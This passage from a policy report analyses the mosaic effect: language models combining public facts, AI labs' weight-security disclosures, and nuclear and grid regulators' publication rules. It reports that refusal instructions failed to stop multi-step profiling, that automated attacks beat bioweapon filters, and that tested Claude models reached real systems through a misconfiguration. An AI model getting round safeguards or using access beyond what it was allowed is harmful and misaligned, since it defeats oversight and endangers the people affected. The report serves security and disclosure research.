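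| Program using GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 14 minutes |
| Program using GPT-4.1, second group | 68 | 92% | 6 minutes |

The abstract reports over 90 percent accuracy within 10 minutes for less than $3, but the price is for the Gemini version, which took about 21 minutes. That price is still very low, and newer models have since overtaken all three models. Instructions telling the models to refuse privacy-invading tasks blocked almost nothing, because each step looked like routine data processing.

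Some of the program's findings were true examples of the mosaic effect. One volunteer had posted from cafés in one city during the week, from a second city at weekends, and from expensive restaurants in both. The program inferred the volunteer's weekly commute, the location of the family home and a rough level of wealth, none of which appeared in any single source.

But the accuracy figures combine such inferences with facts anyone could look up, such as degrees and awards. At 93 percent accuracy, about seven facts in a profile of 96 are false, and an attacker wouldn't know which. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their groups were small and that academics, who made up half of their main participants, leave an unusually large public record. Because they studied people rather than organisations, their results are most relevant to an attacker who wants to deceive or recruit a company's employees,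 and don't measure how well a program would find a weakness in its network.

Other evidence suggests caution about what these tools can do. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies. More than twenty identified invented facts as a problem, but researchers had measured how often they occur in the full output of only one system built for this kind of intelligence work. That system had an error rate of 4 percent, under favourable conditions that nobody else can reproduce.

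Al Ameen's September 2026 preprint is about organisations and more directly addresses what someone can learn from a public record. Besides the four language models, he tested a program of his own. The full version of the program, which guesses when it finds no evidence, gave 512 correct answers about his invented firms, but 465 of them were guesses. Most of these guesses were a correct "no" to a question such as whether someone was about to buy the firm. Firms don't normally announce that nobody is buying them, so nothing had leaked in these cases.

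The record may be unsafe even on the 56 questions that no reader answered correctly. When Al Ameen added the sixth reader, the number fell from 61 to 56, and a better reader might lower it again.

He then added 64 articles that together stated 363 private facts in ordinary prose to the firms' public records, and asked the same four language models the same questions. The new articles led each model to give between 199 and 255 more correct answers. A fact that a publisher states plainly is therefore now quite likely to reach anyone who asks a model about the firm, even if the fact appears in the middle of a long interview.

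Making public documents easier to read and search can raise or lower the added risk of a release. Suppose an attacker can spot a weakness only by combining fact A, which is in an obscure public document, with fact B, which an auditor may publish. If the attacker has a 10 percent chance of finding A, publishing B has a 10 percent chance of exposing the weakness. If a language model raises the chance of finding A to 80 percent, publishing B becomes eight times as risky.

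Suppose instead that B reveals the weakness by itself, and that an attacker might also work B out from documents that are already public. If language models raise the chance of that from 10 to 80 percent, the chance that publication gives the attacker B for the first time falls from 90 to 20 percent, so the models have made publication less risky. "AI can piece anything together" is therefore a poor reason to withhold a finding unless someone has checked which situation applies. The publisher can check by running the same models over the public record, though another reader might work out more from it.

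Language models can also create new information for an attacker to collect. Companies use them to research questions that draw on both internal documents and the web, and the web searches can reveal what the documents contain. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,001 research tasks, using invented company documents and a second model that saw only the searches. In one example, two searches about a shop's growth in online traffic in 2020 and a third about the figure 15 percent together suggested that the shop's traffic had grown by 15 percent. One small model leaked something private in 34.0 percent of its attempts, and special training cut that to 6.5 percent. An attacker would have to see the searches to exploit such leaks, for example by running the search service or a browser extension. The leaks therefore add to what some attackers know without making anything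 public.

Al Ameen also tested whether vaguer wording protects a fact. He took 188 planted facts that his program could recover and replaced each with a true but coarser statement. For example, he changed the board of directors to the firm's "senior governance" in a sentence about who gives final approval to major decisions. This hid 186 of the facts from his program, and he deleted the other two. Before these changes, the four language models had each recovered between 114 and 158 of the facts. Afterwards, three recovered none and the other recovered one. Deleting every fact worked about as well but took more editing and left gaps that a reader might notice. Adding harmless true sentences around the facts didn't hide them.

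He admits that this was an easy test because each fact appeared in only one place and nothing else in the record supported it. The firms were invented, he had read their records many times while building his program, and he reports no margins of error. The planted facts were stated outright, so the experiment measures how well models find a sentence, not how well they combine several that reveal nothing alone. Neither his preprint nor the one on profiling people measures how often individually harmless security findings combine to reveal a usable weakness.

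In a smaller experiment, he used 32 facts, consisting of the number of children and the email provider for each of sixteen invented people, and stored each fact in two separate records. When he deleted one record of each fact, his program could still recover all 32. When he deleted both, the program had no evidence left, but guessing the most common answer was still right for 22 of them.

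## Repeated public statements about a lab's weight security

Most of what outsiders know about weight security at the leading AI laboratories comes from the laboratories' own documents. The laboratories keep publishing new ones, some because the law requires it and others because they promised to in their safety policies. Someone who wants to steal a model can study several years of statements about the same defences.

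### What laboratories publish

The shortest kind of statement is a claim that the lab meets a particular level. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published with its model Claude Opus 4, is an example. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, and differs from level 3 on RAND's scale. To meet the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic must judge itself "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The company had not decided that Opus 4 needed this much protection, and it kept the option of returning to its earlier level. If the level later fell, readers could not conclude that the defences had got worse, because Anthropic might have decided that the model was less dangerous than it had feared.

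The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends RAND-based security levels for particular dangerous capabilities as targets, but does not state that the company has met them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold for a dangerous capability needs sufficient safeguards even during development. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might cross that threshold for cyber attacks. Anyone who read both OpenAI documents could infer that the company would have to show strong safeguards soon or break its own rule. The inference revealed nothing new, because OpenAI announced in the same post that it was strengthening its safeguards.

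Lists of controls contain more detail. Anthropic's ASL-3 report describes four of its new security measures in some detail and says there are more than 100. One is two-party control, which requires an employee who needs the weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval for temporary access. Another limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If a model's weights took up one terabyte and the limit were 10 megabytes a second, copying them out would take about 28 hours, which would give a security team a day to notice. A thief gains little from knowing that such a limit exists, but would gain much more from knowing the actual limit and the amount of traffic that sets off an alarm, both of which Anthropic left out.

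Anthropic's (2026) policy page also lists the controls the company was planning in October 2024. Anthropic presented its May 2025 list as a selection, so a reader who compares the two lists has very little reason to think that a control missing from the later one was unfinished.

Readers can learn from a statement of scope which attackers a standard does not cover. ASL-3 covers criminal hackers, corporate espionage teams and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods, but not states that single out Anthropic. In May 2025 the company also excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, which it defined as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. It did so because the few employees who might be able to steal a model did not much affect the risk from models at that level, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).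 The company does not promise to stop groups it leaves out of scope, though its defences may still stop many of their members.

Roadmaps describe defences that a laboratory has yet to build. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) sets dated goals and logs every change to them. The old versions stay online in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), so readers can compare them without having saved copies. In May 2026 the company moved one research deadline from 15 May to 30 September so that it could first put the resources into a broad programme of security improvements. It later corrected a typing error in the main text, which had given the new deadline as 15 September. A reader who compared two saved copies without the log could easily have mistaken that correction for a second delay. In October the company reported that it had broadly met the goal.

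Anthropic, at least, has published more test results for misuse safeguards than for weight security. In October 2026 it reported that an automated system had matched or beaten the best human attempt to get past its biological weapons filters in all 24 comparisons. The ASL-3 report has nothing so specific about attempts to steal weights. Anthropic wrote that outside auditors had made important suggestions about its planned controls, but it didn't say what they were. It also listed its security certificates, which show that it passed but not what it nearly failed. It did publish one number that outsiders could check against a promise and that would probably not help an attacker. The standard anticipated that 5 to 10 percent of employees would work on security, and 5.2 percent did, counting "security-adjacent" roles.

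Incident reports can show how well a laboratory and its partners control what enters and leaves their systems, even when no weights are stolen. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) followed up three such incidents, in which Claude models got into real computer systems during tests after a misconfiguration at an outside test provider gave them internet access. OpenAI had a similar incident that summer. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, it responded by tightening the isolation of its research systems, their network access and their permissions. A thief would learn little about where to look from such broad categories.

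Some documents combine several of these kinds of statements. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with specific regulatory obligations in mind, has sections on security, model reporting and incidents. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must describe the company's security measures and any noteworthy changes since the previous one, which saves an attacker part of the work of comparing reports.

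Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is 186 pages long. It came out on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's post, notes that offensive cyber had no chapter but came up repeatedly elsewhere, including in the appendix on weight security and the lists of incidents. The post gathers these scattered passages for other security professionals, and an attacker would gather them in the same way.

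### A fictional laboratory with eight control areas

Suppose a laboratory divides its security into eight control areas, such as staff accounts, suppliers and buildings. Exactly one has a serious weakness, and as far as an attacker knows, it is equally likely to be any of the eight. The attacker checks the areas one at a time until they find the weakness. With n areas left, this takes (n + 1) / 2 checks on average, which is 4.5 checks for all eight.

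The laboratory then makes three statements over a year. In the first, it announces that outside testers found no serious problems in four named areas. In the second, it says that two more areas have no serious problems. In the third, it thanks its engineers for emergency work on one of the remaining two areas.

The last column of the table adds the assumption that each check of a sound area has a 10 percent chance of raising an alarm that ends the attack.

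| Statements the attacker has read | Areas left | Average checks | Chance of reaching the weakness without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 4.5 | 71% |
| First | 4 | 2.5 | 86% |
| First and second | 2 | 1.5 | 95% |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Second only | 6 | 3.5 | 78% |

A press officer who looked at the second statement alone would conclude that it leaves an attacker with 3.5 checks, but an attacker who had also read the first would need only 1.5. The second statement removes one check in either case, but the officer underestimates how close the attacker already was. Measured in bits, the second statement reveals more when the attacker has read the first. It gives about 0.4 bits alone and 1 bit after the first, because by then it halves the remaining possibilities.

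The third statement would reveal the area even if the laboratory had published nothing else, so it is an ordinary leak and not an example of the mosaic effect. But after the other two statements, it saves only half a check on average. A reviewer who counted only what each statement adds to the existing record might therefore approve it, even though it is the worst of the three.

If an inside source has already told an attacker which area is weak, the attacker needs one check at the start of the year and one at the end. The attacker gains nothing from the public statements except perhaps some confidence in the source.

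These results depend heavily on how likely each wrong check is to raise an alarm. If the chance were only 1 percent, the attacker would have a 97 percent chance of reaching the weakness before reading any of the laboratory's statements, and reading them would make almost no difference. If it were 30 percent, the attacker would start at 39 percent and have much more to gain from reading. Published findings therefore help attackers most against a laboratory that is good at catching people who look in the wrong place.

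The example makes publication look riskier by assuming a single weakness that stays in one place, testers who never make mistakes, and an attacker who can exploit anything they find. In practice, the emergency work mentioned in the third statement might be finished before anyone could exploit the weakness.

### The argument for serious risk, premise by premise

The argument that repeated statements put model weights in serious danger needs five premises:

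1. Attackers collect a laboratory's statements and compare them.
2. Together, the statements reveal something about its present defences that none reveals alone.
3. The attackers could not easily learn it another way.
4. It stays true until they attack.
5. Knowing it makes them much more likely to succeed.

All five have to hold for the same attacker and the same fact. If each had an independent 70 percent chance, all five would hold about 17 percent of the time. That might still be too high when the loss is a dangerous model that nobody can take back. The entries in this table are judgements, not measurements.

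| Premise | State services | Criminal groups | Insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. They collect and compare | Almost certainly | Some do | They have little need to |
| 2. The combination reveals more | Sometimes | Less often | Sometimes |
| 3. They have no easier way to learn it | Often false | Often true | Mostly false |
| 4. It stays true long enough | For designs, yes; for flaws, doubtful | For flaws, only if they are quick | Usually |
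| 5. It makes success much more likely | Rarely | Only for skilled groups | Yes, if it concerns monitoring |

A state intelligence service can collect everything a laboratory publishes for less than the cost of one analyst. Language models have made this cheap for criminals too, although most gangs probably have easier ways to make money than stealing a model.

Whether combining the statements reveals anything new depends partly on what each attacker already has. A state may hold stolen documents. An insider may recognise the system behind a vague sentence in a Risk Report because they remember it being down for two days in March. Most criminals have only the public record and whatever passwords they can buy. The content of the statements matters at least as much. Level claims and lists of controls mostly combine into a fuller description of the design, and a good design should stay secure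 even when attackers have that description, whereas results for named areas combine in the way the fictional laboratory's did.

The third premise is weakest when applied to insiders. Anthropic shares the unredacted roadmap with all full-time employees, and its current policy requires that at least 200 of them receive each Risk Report unredacted. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance received those reports. The company narrowed the group because some of the material was highly sensitive and its workforce was growing. Cutting a passage from the public version hides nothing from the people who still get the full one, or from a foreign intelligence service that recruits one of them. A criminal group without such a source has the most to learn from publication. States fall between insiders and such groups, because a human source can be out of date or lying, and an official statement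 helps them check what the source says.

Any statement released before a flaw is repaired is a concern because some attackers can act quickly. An intelligence service that already has a foothold in the laboratory's network could use a new statement the same day, and criminals with ready-made tools can also move fast. A service that spends a year preparing may find that the laboratory has already repaired the flaw.

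As for the last premise, a system at RAND's level 3 would probably not stop a leading state service anyway. If that service already has an 80 percent chance of success, a statement can add at most 20 percentage points, though it might save the service time or lower its risk of exposure. An unskilled gang's chance is near zero with or without the statement. The most worrying case under this premise is an insider who can already reach the weights and mainly fears getting caught, because a sentence about a gap in monitoring could persuade that person to try.

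The argument fails at a different step for each type of attacker. It is strongest for a skilled group that has no inside source and reads a specific statement about an unrepaired weakness. Such groups exist but are probably few. When Anthropic set the scope of ASL-3, it estimated that about ten non-state groups had state-level resources or backing and could develop new kinds of attack. Some smaller states belong in the same category, and so might a leading intelligence service that has failed to recruit an insider.

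### Which statements add the most risk

The following order is analysis too. It rests on the three factors in the formula for added risk, without putting numbers on them.

| Rank | Kind of statement | Why it ranks here | What would lower the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test results for named areas | They point to a weakness or rule out the places around it | Repairing first, or giving one overall result |
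| 2 | Incident reports | They describe something that worked at least once | Repairing first |
| 3 | Roadmaps | They show what is unfinished and for how long | Describing the goal and not the present gap |
| 4 | Lists of controls | They help with planning but mostly describe a design | Leaving out settings and exceptions |
| 5 | Limits of scope | They show what a laboratory doesn't promise, but not where to look | Little needed |
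| 6 | Claims to meet a level | They reduce all the defences to one fact | Little needed |

The order of roadmaps and lists is the least certain part. A vague roadmap is safer than a list that names products and versions.

An incident report can be much less useful to attackers if it is published after the gap it describes has closed. According to The Next Web, Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 report that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. By August, nobody could exploit the gap. The eleven months Anthropic took to notice it were still informative, because they might interest an attacker who wants to know how closely the company watches its own systems, but the public would want to know about the delay too.

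A laboratory's claim to meet a security level is last in the table only while the laboratory keeps making it, because readers would draw conclusions if a regular report stopped including it.

### Outsiders combine the same documents

People who want to know whether a laboratory keeps its promises also have to piece together scattered documents. Habryka did this in *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, posted on LessWrong while version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) was in force. The policy's ASL-3 standard promised protection against corporate espionage teams. Habryka linked that promise to public announcements about the companies that host Anthropic's models, and argued that the defences probably could not stop espionage teams at those companies, which would mean Anthropic was breaking its own policy. He had sent the company roughly the same argument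 a month or two before he published it.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extended its ASL-3 protections, without exception, to every environment where its models run. He could not discuss particular partnerships. Holden, another commenter on the company's side, answered that the policy didn't cover this threat because it excluded sophisticated insiders.

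Habryka and Holden then disagreed about who counts as an insider. Habryka thought any ordinary reader would take the word to mean Anthropic's own staff. Holden thought it could also cover people at partner companies with authorised access to the weights. But the policy's definition refers to access to "systems that process model weights", which is a broader group, and Holden admitted he didn't know why it was worded that way. He had the impression that the company met the standard, though he didn't know all the details. Habryka put the chance that a neutral judge would prefer his reading at 75 percent. Neither persuaded the other, but Holden promised to argue for clearer wording in the next version.

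Habryka thought that a theft of this kind was unlikely, and cared more about whether the policy meant anything. He found a real ambiguity in an important promise by reading the public documents, but he couldn't tell from them whether Anthropic had broken it, because that depended on arrangements with partners that Clinton couldn't describe. Habryka accepted that it is hard to give outsiders something they can verify without also helping attackers, and he got a few further comments off the record. Published evidence also helped the company's side, as when one commenter defended the security of hosting companies by citing a provider's published design and an independent review of it, although Habryka did not find this conclusive.

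His post was itself a small example of the mosaic effect, and an attacker could read it too. It probably added little risk, because a state service or a rival company could have made the same connection from the same announcements, and knowing that a promise might not cover someone is very different from knowing how to steal anything. Customers and policymakers benefited by learning that a sentence they might have relied on had two quite different meanings.

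A lab that publishes more about its security exposes itself to more criticism. *Closing the AI Security Gap* used company documents to judge that security at the leading AI companies was roughly at RAND's level 3. Drawing on Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which has a section on notable security controls, the paper matched some of the company's measures to the requirements for level 4. There was some evidence that OpenAI was taking similar steps, but less public detail about them. Outsiders therefore can't tell from these documents which company is better protected.

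Candid reports can also earn trust. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) says he had doubted that the reports would be worth much, but changed his mind after reading the August one because Anthropic had volunteered alarming facts. His approval depended on the company "not silently omitting the worst of it", which nobody can check from the public text alone.

In the forum thread, Holden had also come to think the policy was probably too detailed. Anthropic rewrote it in February 2026. The current version no longer defines future levels by a list of required controls, an approach the company now calls "overly rigid", and instead calls for a strong argument that the risk is low. Such a policy gives attackers less information to combine, but it also contains fewer definite promises for someone like Habryka to check.

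## How nuclear and electricity regulators publish security findings

US regulators of nuclear plants and the electricity grid already report repeatedly on the security of private companies whose failures would harm other people. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, names the plants it inspects but withholds the details of its security findings. For a decade, the electricity regulators published the details of their findings but withheld the companies' names. They then considered an approach similar to the NRC's, but eventually decided to withhold both names and details.

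### What the NRC made secret after September 2001

Before the September 11 attacks, the NRC released almost all its documents, including security results. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, the NRC considered around 1999 whether those results could help saboteurs and decided that the indicators and short descriptions it planned to publish posed no undue risk (UCS, 2008).

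In April 2002 the NRC told its staff to withhold information that would give a terrorist "a clear and significant benefit". In May 2004 the commissioners extended this to anything that "could reasonably be expected to be useful" to an attacker. The NRC's executive director turned the broader standard into detailed guidance in *Withholding Sensitive Unclassified Information Concerning Nuclear Power Reactors from Public Disclosure* (Reyes, 2004).

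Reyes separated how a plant works from how its operator protects it. Staff could release a plant's coordinates, its evacuation routes and a general account of its systems, because anyone could find these elsewhere. They could release an analysis of whether a building would survive high winds, but not of whether it would survive an explosive charge. If important safety equipment was out of service, they would usually delay the news until this was no longer the case. Reyes also warned that secrecy might only hinder a knowledgeable attacker, and that it was sometimes better to assume the information was public and strengthen the plant's security accordingly.

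Security inspections were treated more strictly. The commissioners approved the guidance in November 2004, and according to the NRC's web page of inspection reports, that decision is the source of its rule against publishing specific security findings and performance indicators. The NRC had also temporarily closed public access to its online document library. In their memo, *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 2004), the commissioners told staff to reopen the library quickly but to make sure they removed any remaining questionable documents "this time".

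In 2007 the NRC began redacting and releasing many of the safety documents it had withheld, according to the blog beSpacific. The agency also resumed publishing security findings, but only in outline.

### What a cover letter reveals

In April 2006 the NRC's commissioners agreed to publish the cover letter of each future security inspection report (Smith, 2006, *NRC Increases the Amount of Security-Related Info Released*). The letter states whether inspectors found any problems at the plant and that the operator has corrected them or taken other measures in the meantime, but it doesn't describe the problems.

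The NRC rates findings at power plants as Green (very low significance), White, Yellow or Red (high significance). By 2008 the public could learn only whether a security finding was Green or "greater-than-Green". *Options for Security Openness, Transparency, and Reactor Oversight Process Improvements* (Borchardt, 2008), by the NRC's executive director, proposed that the NRC publish, for each named plant, a finding's exact colour, its general area (such as access control) and whether it came from a mock attack. Staff would release a finding only if it disclosed no vulnerability, could not help anyone plan an attack, and concerned a problem that the operator had corrected or adequately compensated for.

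These tests are sensible for a single finding, but they would miss some of what several findings reveal together. Suppose a plant's letters showed a White finding on access control in three inspections out of four. Each letter would describe a problem the operator had already fixed, but together they would suggest that the plant was bad at controlling access and might soon have another gap. Residents would also want to know this, and might reasonably think it more important than any single finding.

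The commissioners decided on the proposal on 21 January 2009, according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements Memoranda (SRM) for 2008*. Two weeks later, the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO) wrote in *POGO's Message to NRC* that the commissioners had voted against their staff on a "security information transparency issue". POGO almost certainly meant this proposal, because the NRC still tells the public only whether a finding is Green or worse.

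The NRC later put security results back into the public table it uses to rate each plant's overall performance, according to a notice reposted in TMIA's *NRC Completes Reintegration Of Security Into Reactor Oversight Process Assessments*. This may reveal a little more than the NRC intends, because the agency responds more strongly to more serious findings. A reader who sees how closely it is supervising a plant could sometimes guess a finding's hidden colour.

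### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The NRC's most realistic test is the force-on-force exercise, in which a mock adversary attacks a plant. The NRC inspects each site this way every three years. Inspectors walk the site, study the guards' positions and play out attacks on a model of the plant. They then design scenarios to probe possible weaknesses, with help from active-duty members of the military's Special Operations Command.

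At a power plant, the mock attackers try to reach and pretend to destroy a "target set", a minimum combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably cause significant damage to the reactor core or spent fuel. They have the capabilities of the "design-basis threat", the adversary that the NRC requires operators to be able to defeat. One team of guards takes part while another protects the plant as usual. Electronic equipment simulates the weapons.

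The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* for 2025 pools the results of 18 inspections, each with two planned exercises. One inspection was at a fuel facility licensed to handle highly enriched uranium, and the rest were at power plants.

| Result | What it means | Exercises in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The operator carried out its defence plan effectively | 30 |
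| Marginal | The guards saved part of the target set, but the attackers reached the rest | 1 |
| Ineffective | The operator did not show that it could carry out its plan effectively | 2 |
| Indeterminate | Something unusual made the outcome impossible to judge | 0 |
| Cancelled | Bad weather (two) or a lapse in government funding (one) | 3 |

Of the completed exercises, 91 percent were effective. Eight exercises were ineffective from 2018 to 2025, with no more than two in any year. The public report doesn't name the sites that performed poorly, but Congress receives a second, nonpublic document with more detail.

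A careful reader can partly undo the pooling. The NRC mentions that every ineffective exercise led to a Green finding, and it says elsewhere in the same report that it doesn't assign colours to findings at fuel facilities, so both ineffective exercises must have been at power plants. This is a small, probably harmless example of the mosaic effect, and it works because one site in the pool follows different rules. If the clues had pointed to a fuel facility instead, readers could have narrowed a failure down to two sites, because the NRC oversees only two such facilities, in Virginia and Tennessee.

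The Green findings also support one of the critics' complaints. An operator that fails to show it can defend its plant gets the same public colour as one with a minor fault in its paperwork. There may be a good reason, such as a weakness the operator fixed at once or an unusually hard exercise, but outsiders cannot check.

When the NRC asked for comments in 2008, members of the public said they wanted to know how well each plant performed overall, and particularly in these exercises. POGO's *Public Comment* (2008) called the annual report and the cover letters "meaningless to the public". UCS claimed the NRC's information blackout served to avoid bad press about poor exercise results. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, thought the NRC was already very open and had struck a reasonable balance.

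POGO's best evidence came from another agency, the Department of Energy, where an exercise had gone badly in a scenario about an improvised nuclear device. The department took temporary measures, but according to POGO it ordered important improvements in training and weapons testing only after a major news magazine reported the failure. This is one case, chosen by a campaigner, and the order of events doesn't prove that the article caused the improvements. But it suggests that a private report to the people responsible may not be enough to get expensive repairs made. UCS's claim about motives is harder to support, because the NRC had an obvious security reason for secrecy after 2001, though a rule adopted for security can also protect an operator from embarrassment.

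Totals can also mislead people about whether security is improving. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program* for 2023 counted 168 findings from 184 inspections. In 2025, 162 inspections produced 64 findings, or 0.4 per inspection, down from 0.9. Better security may explain some of the drop, but in June 2025 the NRC also told inspectors to carry out only the minimum number of checks each procedure required, and fewer checks normally find fewer problems.

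Cyber security inspections produced 41 of the 61 findings at power plants in 2025. Attackers can learn from this that plants often fall short on cyber security, but not which plants or how. The NRC now runs mock attacks itself, but after the inspection cycle that ends in 2028, it plans to watch a single exercise run by the operator instead. This would make the mock attacks less independent, and later results may not be comparable with today's.

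### Ten years of anonymous penalty notices

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees the high-voltage electricity grid. It relies on the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit, to write and enforce security rules for the companies that run the grid. When NERC fines a company, it sends FERC a notice of penalty, which describes the violation, the weaknesses it may have caused and the repairs. The fine takes effect 31 days later unless the company or FERC seeks a review.

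NERC filed its first notice for a breach of the cyber security rules in July 2010 and published a version without the company's name. It also left the name out of the public version of every later notice except one, which concerned the Southwestern Power Administration. This federal body argued that FERC had limited authority to fine it, so readers could not have understood the case without knowing its name. The public versions typically described the violation and the repairs, and sometimes gave significant details about computers and operating systems.

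In 2006, FERC thought that naming a company with a vulnerable system could let attackers concentrate on that company. Hiding the name therefore made it fairly safe to publish the rest.

FERC received its first FOIA request for the name of a violator in 2018, and many more followed. For each notice, FERC staff had to decide whether the name would help an attacker who combined it with the details already online. They might release the name of a company that had broken an old administrative rule about keeping logs, for example, but not one whose notice described something an attacker could use. Staff could withhold a name that met the definition of critical electric infrastructure information, which a 2015 law exempts from FOIA.

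This was an unusually clear case of two disclosures revealing more together than separately. Attackers would have learned little from just a list of companies that had once paid fines, or just an anonymous description of a badly configured server. FERC had published the descriptions for years, assuming the names would stay secret, so each name it released showed which company an old description was about.

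In August 2019, FERC and NERC staff proposed a new disclosure format in FERC's *Notice of White Paper* (2019). NERC would disclose the company's name, the standard it violated and the amount of the fine, but not which requirement within the standard it broke, the details of the violation or the repairs. NERC would file the notice only after the company finished the repairs.

The staffs admitted that naming companies might lead hackers to scan their systems or send their employees deceptive emails. But they thought the existing format had a similar problem, because employees might leak a company's name or readers might work it out from "seemingly insignificant details". Readers would then have both the name and the details.

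Joint Trade Associations (2019), which included large industrial users of electricity, and the ISO-RTO Council (2019), which represents regional grid operators, filed objections. The main security worry was that even the short notice would give attackers pieces of information to combine. The name would identify the careless company, the standard would show roughly where it had been careless, and the size of the fine would suggest how badly. Attackers could then look for the company's suppliers or read its job adverts.

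This path is plausible, but it would lose much of its value if publication waited for the repairs. The notices would still give evidence of the company's habits, and older notices could make that evidence more revealing. If a company broke the same rule again and NERC named it, a reader might recognise the company in an anonymous notice from several years earlier and learn the details that the new format withheld. The proposal covered only future notices.

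In September 2020 the staffs reversed their position, concluding in their second white paper that the security risks outweighed any benefit from transparency, as S&P Global (2020) reported. NERC would stop publishing even the redacted notices, according to Utility Dive.

| Disclosure format | Company's name | Standard and fine | Details of violation and repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from 2010 | Hidden | Public | Largely public |
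| 2019 proposal | Public | Public | Hidden |
| 2020 decision | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

Tyson Slocum of Public Citizen, the consumer group that also represented the requesters in *Long*, called this "a complete 180". The danger of combining names with details is a good reason to publish only one of them, but a weaker reason to publish neither. The staffs could fairly answer that FOIA requests and leaks had made anonymity unreliable, so the details were no longer safe to publish. But the 2019 proposal also withheld the details, so that argument supports it at least as well as the 2020 decision.

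Michael Mabee, a campaigner who had commended the 2019 proposal, wanted FERC to disclose more. Mabee (2019) treats public scrutiny of violators and their regulators as part of what keeps the grid secure. Under the 2020 decision, customers can't tell whether their electricity company breaks the rules every year or has never broken them, and a company with a bad record no longer has to worry that a FOIA request will expose it. We don't know whether this has made companies more careless, because NERC stopped publishing the notices that might have shown it.

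### The study of critical substations

FERC also produced a security finding that was dangerous because of the analysis behind it. In March 2014 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on a FERC study which found that attackers could cause a coast-to-coast blackout by disabling nine of the country's roughly 55,000 transmission substations on a hot summer day. The newspaper did not list the critical substations.

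Substations stand in the open, and many appear on maps and satellite images, but most of the detailed data that companies give FERC about how power flows between them is restricted. Even someone with all the data would still have to find the right combination of substations. There are about 10³⁷ ways to choose nine from 55,000, though a search would start with the busiest substations rather than try every combination. Still, most of the sensitive information came from modelling what would happen when several substations failed together, and a review that checked each map or dataset separately would have missed it.

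The compilation rule doesn't cover a new analysis like this study, but an agency can classify such an analysis directly. The Energy Department's inspector general reported in April 2014 that FERC should have classified at least one presentation about the grid's weak points when it was created.

The published number, nine, was much less dangerous than the list. It might encourage an attacker by suggesting that a small group could do enormous damage, but it doesn't identify the targets. It also gave legislators and the public a reason to ask whether companies were guarding their most important substations. But outsiders couldn't check the number without a model and data good enough to produce the list.

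### What transfers to AI laboratories

Withholding names would work badly for AI laboratories. NERC could describe a violation without identifying the company because it oversees a great many companies. There are only a handful of leading AI laboratories, so the size of a computing cluster or the date of an incident could be enough to identify one. The format that FERC and NERC proposed in 2019 suits laboratories better because it remains safe even when the name is public.

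Pooling has the same weakness. If the two ineffective exercises in 2025 were at different power plants, a reader who knew which 17 plants the NRC had inspected would give each plant a 12 percent chance of having had an ineffective exercise. If two of five laboratories failed, the reader would give each laboratory a 40 percent chance of having failed.

Waiting until a weakness is fixed transfers much better to laboratories. The NRC's staff in 2008 and the electricity regulators' staff in 2019 both made it a condition of release, and it works regardless of how many laboratories there are. Laboratories may also be able to publish sooner, because replacing software is often quicker than rebuilding a fence. However, someone has to confirm the repair, and the NRC's looser version, which accepts temporary measures, would be risky for a weakness that attackers can exploit remotely.

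The nuclear timetable is far too slow for laboratories. The NRC sent Congress its 2025 results on 16 June 2026, when a result from January 2025 was 17 months old. Guard posts and walls may not have changed much in that time, but suppose a laboratory has a 10 percent chance each month of changing its systems enough to make a test result obsolete. The chance that the result still held would be 73 percent after three months and only 17 percent after 17 months, so a laboratory would need testing several times a year.

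Laboratories could copy the basic design of the mock attacks, in which the tester says in advance what kind of attacker the defenders must stop and what counts as failure. They should not copy the colour scale unless a failed defence gets a different colour from a trivial fault. An auditor should treat any ranking of a laboratory's most important controls as FERC should have treated its study, even if every control on it is already public.

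The NRC's secrecy is easier to accept because the agency's own inspectors see the details and it can order a plant to shut down. No US agency yet has comparable powers over an AI laboratory's security, so if a laboratory published only an NRC-style cover letter, the public would have to take more on trust than it does with a nuclear plant.

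## Disclosure formats that limit what can be combined

A disclosure format is a set of rules on what a public statement contains, how detailed it is and when it appears. A laboratory should adopt its format before it knows its results, because readers can learn something from a choice made afterwards. In a retail case that Al Ameen recounts, investors estimated a shop's sales from its sequential order numbers, so the shop began skipping numbers. Timed counts of the orders then exposed the skipping.

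No format stops every kind of combination, and some of them make another kind easier.

### A fixed list of questions

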